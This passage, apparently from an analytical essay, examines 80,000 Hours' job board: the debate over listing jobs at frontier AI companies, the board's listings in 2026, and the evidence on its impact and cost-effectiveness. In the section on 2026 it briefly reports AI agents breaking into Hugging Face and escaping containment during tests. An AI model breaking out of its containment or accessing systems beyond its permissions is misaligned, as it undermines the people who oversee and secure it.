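However, people who know about a company may not know about a particular vacancy there. OpenAI advertises far more jobs than the board lists, and most of the others have nothing to do with safety. Staff who pick out the relevant ones save readers time and may show them work they had never considered. Tomasz, the bank's security engineer from the previous section, has certainly heard of OpenAI, but may never have thought of guarding its models as a way to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Elizabeth left security jobs out of her question for this reason. Researchers who already work on AI safety are much less likely to need someone to point out relevant jobs.

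Another reader, JackM, argued that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for somebody who cared about safety to have them. He thought that people who want to stop OpenAI from destroying the world are the kind who read 80,000 Hours, and that one who succeeded could do an enormous amount of good.

Raemon answered that caring was not enough. He doubted that even somebody at the 99th percentile of effective altruists could keep their own judgement inside OpenAI, and thought the possibility was worth discussing only from about the 99.5th percentile, or one person in 200. He also expected the typical recruit to do only very slight harm, because OpenAI would otherwise hire somebody similar.

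Those two estimates alone don't justify removing the jobs. Suppose the board sends OpenAI 200 people, of whom 199 each do one unit of harm and one does 1,000 units of good. The listings would have done far more good than harm, even though almost everyone who followed them made a mistake. Raemon's case therefore also depends on his claim that the one suitable person would have good contacts and wouldn't find the job on a public board. Elizabeth makes the same argument, and 80,000 Hours could test it by asking people hired into these jobs how they first heard of them.

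The example also shows why the board might reasonably treat similar jobs differently. A public listing is useful for security jobs because suitable people may not have thought of applying. For alignment research at OpenAI, an adviser could introduce the few people who seem ready for it. That would reach fewer people, but someone could question them first, which Raemon thought a job board couldn't do.

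### How blunt the board should be

Habryka compared 80,000 Hours to a rating agency. He argued that an organisation whose judgements people rely on fails at its main job if it cannot publish negative ones. Many people had trusted what effective altruists said about Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX, and had suffered for it.

Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the comparison but wanted more courtesy. He argued that if 80,000 Hours publicly tells recruits to treat a company as hostile territory, the company may start to distrust anyone who comes from 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours staff would then have to advise people to hide where they got the idea. He added that public bluntness can turn small quarrels into big ones. Habryka thought 80,000 Hours should state its honest opinion, accept any retaliation and never send people into a company as secret agents.

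Cotton-Barratt and Habryka each tried drafting the warning. In his first draft, Cotton-Barratt noted OpenAI's interest in safety, then the complaints of former employees and the pressure on them to sign agreements. Habryka wrote that OpenAI was doing substantial harm, compared a job there to working for a large tobacco company in the hope of making it less harmful, and advised against all jobs except those in safety and computer security. In his next version, Cotton-Barratt kept the tobacco comparison but made it more tentative. He also wrote that it was "not obviously good to help OpenAI with its mission", and mentioned that thoughtful people disagreed about whether to pause AI or speed it up. Habryka called this version reasonable, though he still disagreed with it.

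By the end, their disagreement had little to do with manners. Cotton-Barratt was less sure that building frontier AI does harm, and said that he didn't want to give bad advice or sound overconfident. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the new paragraph would have applied equally well to Anthropic. Cotton-Barratt replied that he would also keep the criticisms specific to OpenAI. A useful warning needs both general and specific criticisms, because a criticism that applies to two frontier AI companies doesn't help an applicant choose between them.

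80,000 Hours has since moved most of the way to Habryka's position. By March 2026, it advised against almost all jobs at OpenAI in its note, which had no softening clause about what thoughtful people believe. It added that OpenAI might create AGI within a decade, in which case safety and security work there could be extremely important, and it invited anyone with an offer to ask for advice.

Geoffrey Miller thought the advertisements were unacceptable however they were worded. He wanted effective altruists to treat work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as shameful, so that the companies would struggle to attract money and talent. He argued that ten years of trying to influence them from the inside had failed, and that it was impossible to stigmatise an industry while recruiting for it.

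Miller is right that the two approaches conflict. But disapproval from effective altruists would mostly affect people who already listen to them. Safety researchers would probably be the first to stay away, while a salesperson who has never heard of effective altruism would apply as before. Miller's plan makes sense if the safety teams achieve nothing, or if the stigma spreads to the general public. 80,000 Hours believes some of the teams' work is valuable, so unlike Miller, it has a reason to keep sending them people.

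### What the board lists in late 2026

The 2024 restriction applied to OpenAI first. That July, Remmelt complained that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic, which by then was also competing to build the most capable models. On 11 November 2026, 80,000 Hours marked all three frontier AI companies in its employer directory as "AI safety, policy & security roles only".

| Company | Jobs listed on 11 November 2026 |
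|---|---|
| Anthropic | 39 |
| Google DeepMind | 28 |
| OpenAI | 28 |

Anthropic had more jobs than any other employer in the directory. Together the three companies had 95 of the 279 openings counted there, about a third. Their real share may be lower, because the directory gave no number for some organisations. Even so, the companies that 80,000 Hours warns about most strongly are among the board's largest advertisers of AI safety work, well ahead of the American government, with 15 jobs, and the British government, with 14.

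Meta and xAI do not appear in the directory. Their absence suggests, but doesn't prove, that 80,000 Hours isn't recommending jobs at either company, because the directory evidently leaves out some employers. It lists no malaria charities, for example, although the board still accepts junior jobs in global health. In the 2024 discussion, one reader mentioned having seen Meta on the board. 80,000 Hours counts xAI, under its newer name SpaceXAI, among the frontier AI companies. It has not published a rule that excludes Meta or xAI.

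The restriction to "safety, policy & security" is looser than the one Barnes described in 2024, which didn't mention policy. In its notes on OpenAI and Anthropic, 80,000 Hours says it is confident only in jobs "working on safety and security issues". A policy job could involve designing rules for dangerous models or lobbying against such rules, and Remmelt complained in 2024 that some of the listed jobs looked like lobbying. The staff may well reject the lobbying jobs, but users can't tell that from the label.

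It is also unclear which jobs count as safety work. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, which takes most of its entries from 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, advertised a job in 2026 as product manager for Anthropic's safeguards, with a salary of $305,000 to $385,000. The work includes designing and deploying protections for frontier models, which could prevent serious misuse but could also help Anthropic sell its products. The Opportunities Board labelled the job "Direct high impact on an important cause", and it gave the same label to an OpenAI job studying the risks of AI that improves itself. This label is simpler and more favourable than 80,000 Hours' current assessment of either company. When one board copies a job from another, it may repeat the recommendation but leave out the warning.

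#### The warning on Anthropic

The longer note on Anthropic is the strictest that 80,000 Hours is known to have published. On 24 November 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 38 jobs at Anthropic under its warning that the frontier AI companies were "gambling with our future". It suggested that users could ask its own advisers to check their case for taking a safety job. The note still describes Anthropic as aiming for "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI, the phrase Remmelt had complained about, but it now calls Anthropic a frontier AI company instead of a safety company.

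The warning on Anthropic's page answers much of the criticism. It directs people to an adviser before they commit, and it makes clear that 80,000 Hours does not endorse the company. But users have to open that page to see it. The directory gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI the same neutral description, as companies with "teams working on alignment, policy, and security", and the board's front page still calls its jobs "handpicked". It is unclear whether Google DeepMind's page carries an equally strong warning.

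The warning also changes what a listing means. 80,000 Hours asks users to treat a listing as a good sign, yet it tells them to turn down these 38 jobs unless they can make a confident case for taking one. Both pieces of advice could be sound if the jobs are excellent for a few people and bad for most. Such jobs belong in Cotton-Barratt's second section, where users would see the caution before the vacancy.

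#### Whether the events of 2026 changed the listings

No public evidence shows that the incidents of 2026 changed which jobs the board lists. 80,000 Hours listed 30 jobs at OpenAI in March, before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and 28 in November. The jobs themselves may have changed, and the drop of two could be ordinary turnover.

The warnings are no better evidence of a reaction. 80,000 Hours was already advising against almost all OpenAI jobs in March, and the harsh wording about Anthropic may date from the same month. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 9 September, and *AISN #81*, an AI safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes a surge of public concern about AI in the days that followed. Two months later the board listed 39 Anthropic jobs, six more than Remmelt counted in 2024.

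80,000 Hours knew about the incidents, and that autumn it put a banner across its website about AI agents "breaking containment". The staff may have reviewed the job listings at the same time and decided that safety and security jobs had become more important, which would be defensible after a year in which AI agents escaped from their tests. They haven't said so publicly, and they haven't said what a company would have to do to be removed from the job board.

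## What is known about the effects

Critics and defenders of the job board disagree about what its users go on to do. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who took up an opportunity in 2024 that they found on the board. It also tracks people who change their career plans, surveys employers and cites surveys of the EA movement. These measures count different things, and the same person can appear in all of them or in none.

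Suppose Helen, the engineering manager from the insurance company, finds a vacancy on the board at a nonprofit that tests AI models. If she gets the job and she or the nonprofit tells 80,000 Hours, she becomes a known placement. She counts as a plan change if she says she might have stayed in insurance without 80,000 Hours' help. If she narrowly loses to another candidate, the nonprofit may still remember her as a top candidate when it answers the employer survey. A survey of effective altruists will include her only if she feels enough a part of the movement to fill it in. None of these measures shows whether the nonprofit tests models better with Helen than it would have with somebody else.

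### Known placements

The 142 placements counted by 80,000 Hours include volunteer projects, grants, contract work, fellowships and scholarships as well as jobs. Some of these matter a lot, such as places on MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, but a small volunteer project adds as much to the total as a senior job.

By mid-2025, 80,000 Hours knew of another 40 placements from 2025. It thinks its counts may be too low by a factor of up to three, because it learns of placements late and many people never report them. If the full factor applies to 2024, the true total for that year was about 426. The board published about 5,500 vacancies in 2024, so if each placement filled a different vacancy, it helped to fill between about 2.6% and 7.7% of them.

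The lower figure is a fairly solid minimum for how many people found a position through the board. The number who would have missed out without it could be lower, since some would have seen the same vacancy on the employer's own website. The headhunters use a stricter test.

80,000 Hours says on its page for donors that people have found jobs through the job board at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies at the centre of the dispute over it, but doesn't say there how many. The number alone wouldn't show the board's effect, which also depends on the work people do at these companies. Given what the board listed before mid-2024, someone who found a job at OpenAI through it then could have been hired as an alignment researcher or as an engineer who builds products.

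### What employers report

In early 2026, 80,000 Hours published the results of a survey of 91 organisations that had used its job board to find candidates. It found about 181 placements that it hadn't known about before. These may have happened in several different years, so they don't show that placements rose from 142 to 181.

Of the 91 organisations, 45 gave usable answers about where their best applicants came from. At these 45, about 20.8% of top candidates came from the job board, though the sample is too small to justify the decimal place. If the figure is a simple average, and the board supplied no top candidates at the other 46 organisations, the average for all 91 would be about 10%. The real figure is probably between the two, unless the other 46 relied on the board more than the 45 did.

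The share of top candidates who come from the job board also differs from the share of the good done by new employees that the board adds. Suppose an employer has five top candidates for each of 100 vacancies, and one of each five comes from the board. If each candidate is equally likely to be the best, the employer hires 20 people from the board. Without the board, it would hire the second-best candidate in those 20 cases. If the second-best person would do 90% as much good, the board adds a tenth of one employee's good in each case. Over the 20 hires, that equals the good done by two employees.

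The gap between the person hired and the employer's next choice may well be larger in AI safety, where some employers leave a post empty if they can't find the right person. But some of the board's candidates would have applied anyway, which makes the benefit smaller. The survey would be more informative if it asked employers how much worse off they would have been with their next choice.

The employers also reported more weak applicants from the board than in 2024. Clicks on the board have grown quickly, and growth that looks like success to 80,000 Hours can mean extra work for a small charity with one person reading applications. Still, the employers did not seem to mind very much, as their median satisfaction with the board as a source of applicants was 8 out of 10, the same as in 2024. But the board is free for them to use, and they may have been reluctant to criticise it to the people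 who decide which vacancies to list.

### Changed plans

By the end of 2022, staff at 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 "plan changes". They count a plan change when someone makes a major decision to take a path with more impact, such as switching to a different problem or starting a doctorate, and says they might not have made it without 80,000 Hours. The staff estimated that the true number was nearer 2,000, since they expect to hear about only a fraction.

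The measure relies heavily on what people believe about themselves. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* describes an earlier version, which counted people who believed their impact had increased. It acknowledges that the organisation ultimately cared about the additional good that resulted, which is much harder to observe.

Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours added the stories of Neel Nanda and Ethan Perez, among others, to its website as plan changes. Nanda is the Google DeepMind researcher who wanted a stronger warning about OpenAI's treatment of its staff, and Perez is known for his safety research at Anthropic. 80,000 Hours also mentions Nanda to donors as an example of how it helps people towards AI safety. If it played a large part in either career, that one case could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

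It is difficult to tell how large a part 80,000 Hours played in somebody's decision. The definition requires only that they *might* not have made it otherwise. One researcher may have got the whole idea of working on AI safety from 80,000 Hours. Another may have been heading there already and arrived two years sooner, in which case 80,000 Hours added only two years of work. Friends, teachers and other EA organisations can also claim credit for the same person's decision.

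The value a person assigns to a plan change also depends heavily on their other beliefs. For example, anyone who thinks people should always refuse jobs at frontier AI companies would consider Nanda's and Perez's careers harmful or of little value.

Published stories also don't show what happens to the average reader, because an organisation tends to publish the ones that went well. The same group of stories includes that of Katie Hearsum, who chairs the board of 80,000 Hours' charity. Her move may have been very valuable, but she is not a typical reader.

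#### The 2019 correction

80,000 Hours was once much more confident in its plan changes. Open Philanthropy had relied on a weighted scale of these changes for its first grant, and by 2018 the scale went up to at least 100. The *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review* reported over 130 changes rated 10 in the organisation's history and described a new effort to produce more changes rated 100, which were mostly moves into senior posts. Donors and researchers typically thought that getting somebody into such a post one to three years sooner was worth over $1 million in donations.

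Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, then contacted some of the people behind the top cases and asked them in more detail what they would have done otherwise. Some gave 80,000 Hours much less credit than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated by a factor of two the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked. When the staff reviewed their ratings, five changes that had scored 100 or more failed the new standard.

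80,000 Hours said the most important mistake it found in 2019 was overestimating its effect on people's careers. It had been too ready to believe that it had changed their direction, especially when they already had ties to EA and might have moved anyway. It had also miscounted the benefit of helping people start jobs sooner. Someone who starts a safety job two years early loses whatever they would have learned in those two years, and the staff had not properly subtracted that loss. They replaced the old ratings with two new systems and became more sceptical of people who credited 80,000 Hours with a change of direction.

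80,000 Hours deserves credit for publishing the result and changing its methods. The correction also shows how much a few follow-up questions can matter. Cotra was working for the main funder and could talk to the people concerned, while most outsiders have only the totals.

The case for 80,000 Hours depends heavily on how many plan changes it has caused. It estimates that an average plan change is worth "hundreds of thousands of dollars" to the world over a lifetime. At $200,000 each, 2,000 plan changes would be worth $400 million, almost seven times the roughly $60 million in donations that 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026. But if only the 604 tracked changes are real, and half of their value would have arisen anyway, the total is also about $60 million.

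The second calculation is too harsh in some ways. It compares benefits up to 2022 with donations up to 2026, and it uses Cotra's factor of two, which applied to an older and looser system. But the $200,000 is the staff's own guess, and nobody has tested it by checking what people achieved. Under reasonable assumptions, therefore, 80,000 Hours could have been a bargain or could have roughly broken even.

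### Surveys of the movement

Surveys of effective altruists provide evidence from people whom 80,000 Hours did not directly choose. The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which about 2,100 people took in 2024. Of those asked, 59% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved in effective altruism, more than named anything else. When asked about the largest influences on their ability to do good, 34% named 80,000 Hours, and only personal contacts were named more often.

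Respondents to the first question could choose as many factors as they liked and picked almost four on average, so the 59% who chose 80,000 Hours did not all consider it decisive. Nearly a fifth of respondents had reached the survey through 80,000 Hours. Excluding them lowers the figure to 53%, but 80,000 Hours still ranks first.

The 34% covers influences over the previous 12 months and combines the website, podcast, advising and job board. About 8% of men and 18% of women named the job board specifically. These figures are high for a list of vacancies, but the respondents already belong to the movement and may have learned about suitable jobs in other ways.

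A bigger limitation is that the survey mostly misses people who tried EA and left, or who found 80,000 Hours off-putting and never joined. It can still pick up some harm. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 9.6% of respondents said that 80,000 Hours had had a negative influence on their involvement. Only personal contacts were named more often, at 13.2%. Both were also among the most common positive influences, and Rethink Priorities suggested that more people reported negative influences from them because more people had come across them.

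Getting people involved in EA has been a less relevant achievement since 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in 2025, and a 2024 survey can't show how well the new strategy works.

#### Open Philanthropy's survey

Open Philanthropy ran a smaller and much more detailed survey in the autumn of 2020 to find out what had helped promising people start work on longtermist problems such as AI risk. It invited 242 people and offered each $200 for their time, and 217 replied. Many spent around three hours on the questions, which covered their life stories as well as particular organisations.

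Open Philanthropy then weighted each person's answers by how much good it expected their career to do. This is a sensible way to deal with differences between careers, but the weights were guesses by a small group of advisers close to Open Philanthropy.

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists 80,000 Hours as one of seven organisations, groups and authors that seemed to have had the most impact across several measures. The others included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writings and local and university EA groups. On one weighted measure, 80,000 Hours came second among the influences that respondents rated.

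This survey is the best published evidence that 80,000 Hours has helped people who matter to its strategy. The response rate of about 90% leaves little room for bias in who replied. The choice of whom to invite is more of a problem, because Open Philanthropy asked advisers to suggest promising people they knew, and some of those advisers worked for organisations that the survey was assessing. Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, who ran the survey, have also been trustees of 80,000 Hours' former parent charity.

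Rose acknowledged that the results were mostly about success stories. They include very little about people who considered the same careers and gave up. He thought most of the effects had occurred between 2015 and 2018, well before the films, the large advertising budgets and the current focus on AI. Open Philanthropy ran a larger survey in 2023 but hasn't published it. It told 80,000 Hours that a similar proportion of respondents had benefited from its influence between 2020 and 2022.

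80,000 Hours' own 2022 user survey is much weaker evidence. In it, 61% of respondents called 80,000 Hours the EA-related resource that had most influenced their careers. But a high figure was almost guaranteed, because 80,000 Hours recruited respondents through channels including its newsletter and podcast, and invited people it already knew it had helped.

### Cost per placement and per hour

The simplest estimate of cost-effectiveness divides what 80,000 Hours spent in 2024 by the number of placements it knows its job board produced that year. A fairer estimate would account for uncounted placements and for delay. 80,000 Hours estimates that people change their plans one to four years after the year they mainly use its services, so many of those who found jobs in 2024 may have started reading in 2022, when it spent much less.

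| Spending | 142 known placements | 426 placements, if the undercount is threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: $10.38 million | $73,000 each | $24,000 each |
| 2022: $6.66 million | $47,000 each | $16,000 each |

None of these figures is the cost of a job board placement, because the spending also paid for the podcast, website, advising and headhunting. The board itself takes fairly little staff time. If it cost $500,000 a year to run (an invented figure), each known placement would cost about $3,500. But the board's budget alone could understate the cost, since people may have found the board only through an advertisement or article that brought them to the website.

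The estimates also don't measure how much good the placements do. If three in four people would have found equally good work anyway, each additional placement in 2024 cost four times as much, or between about $97,000 and $292,000. That could still be excellent value if the person prevents the theft of a dangerous model, but it would be terrible value for a month-long volunteer project.

An average is particularly misleading if a few people do most of the good, as 80,000 Hours believes is often true in the most important fields. If one of the 142 does as much good as all the others together, and that person had never reported their job, the count would be less than 1% lower but would represent only half as much good.

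In a comment on the review by 80,000 Hours (2025), the EA Forum reader Vasco Grilo calculated a cost per hour without using placements. His figure, which also served as a benchmark for the films, rose by about a fifth between 2022 and 2024 because costs grew by 56% and hours by only 30%.

The calculation is a useful warning that growth was becoming more expensive, but it includes marketing costs while leaving out most of the hours that paid marketing brought in. Without the roughly $3 million that 80,000 Hours spent on marketing, the 2024 cost per hour falls from $18 to about $13. The first film would also have sharply lowered the cost per hour in 2025, but donors could not have learned from that drop whether anybody had changed jobs.

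80,000 Hours (2016) told donors it believed that each year's work already justified its cost, but that most of the value of a donation lay in the chance of the organization growing 10 or 100 times larger. It compared asking whether it had justified its costs so far to asking whether Google was profitable in 2000. Its spending has since grown 22-fold. It is hard to say whether its impact has kept up, because it has changed its main measures and nobody can compare a weighted plan change from 2016 with a placement from 2024.

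80,000 Hours also publishes less detail than it used to. According to its *Organisational reviews*, it has replaced in-depth reviews with short updates every six months. In the last of the longer reviews, 80,000 Hours warned that the review's brevity made it "more positively framed than it otherwise would be". It has hired someone to work full-time on understanding its impact, so the staff may know more than they publish.

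### What nobody has measured

None of these measures has a comparison group, which would show what similar people did without 80,000 Hours. Comparing people who had an advising call with people who had none would not solve this, because advisers choose the applicants they expect to help most, and many of those would probably have done well anyway.

80,000 Hours could measure the effect of its advising calls by drawing lots among borderline applicants and asking everyone two years later what they were doing. If 10% of the people without a call had moved into a useful job by then, and 15% of those with one, the trial would need about 680 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. 80,000 Hours makes about 680 calls in half a year. If a call doubled the rate to 20%, 200 people in each group would be enough.

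Such a trial would measure the effect only on borderline applicants. This is a serious weakness, because most of the benefit may come from a few outstanding people whom no adviser would assign at random. The trial would still show whether the calls help borderline applicants. To test the job board, the staff could take pairs of jobs they rate equally, highlight one of each pair at random, and ask the employers how many strong applicants they got.

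Animal Advocacy Careers, which runs the animal welfare job board that 80,000 Hours now recommends, has done more than 80,000 Hours to estimate the value of each job. It interviews everyone it knows it has placed. Its *Program 1 achievements* (2022) explains that it uses the interviews to adjust the value of each placement for the importance of the job and for what would have happened otherwise. Interviewing everyone is much easier for Animal Advocacy Careers, which knew of only eight people who had found jobs through its board between 2021 and mid-2022. But 80,000 Hours could do the same for a random sample of 30 or 40 of its placements and publish the average.

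The biggest gap in the evidence is about harm. 80,000 Hours has disclosed one clear case, from before 2019, in which an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research. The person being advised published work to further their career and later regretted it, because it might help someone develop a dangerous technology. Anyone counting plan changes at the time could easily have recorded this as a success.

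Capabilities work at frontier AI companies could do similar harm on a larger scale, and 80,000 Hours has published no estimate of that harm. Suppose the board has sent 20 people to these companies, and 16 of them each reduce the risk by one unit while the other four each increase it by three units by speeding up AI. Together, the 20 people reduce the risk by four units. If those four each increased the risk by five units instead, the group would increase it by four units overall, with the same number of placements.

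80,000 Hours could start to fill this gap by asking the people it has placed at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI which team they joined, what they work on now and who would have had the job otherwise. It would need to ask more than once, because people's duties can change.
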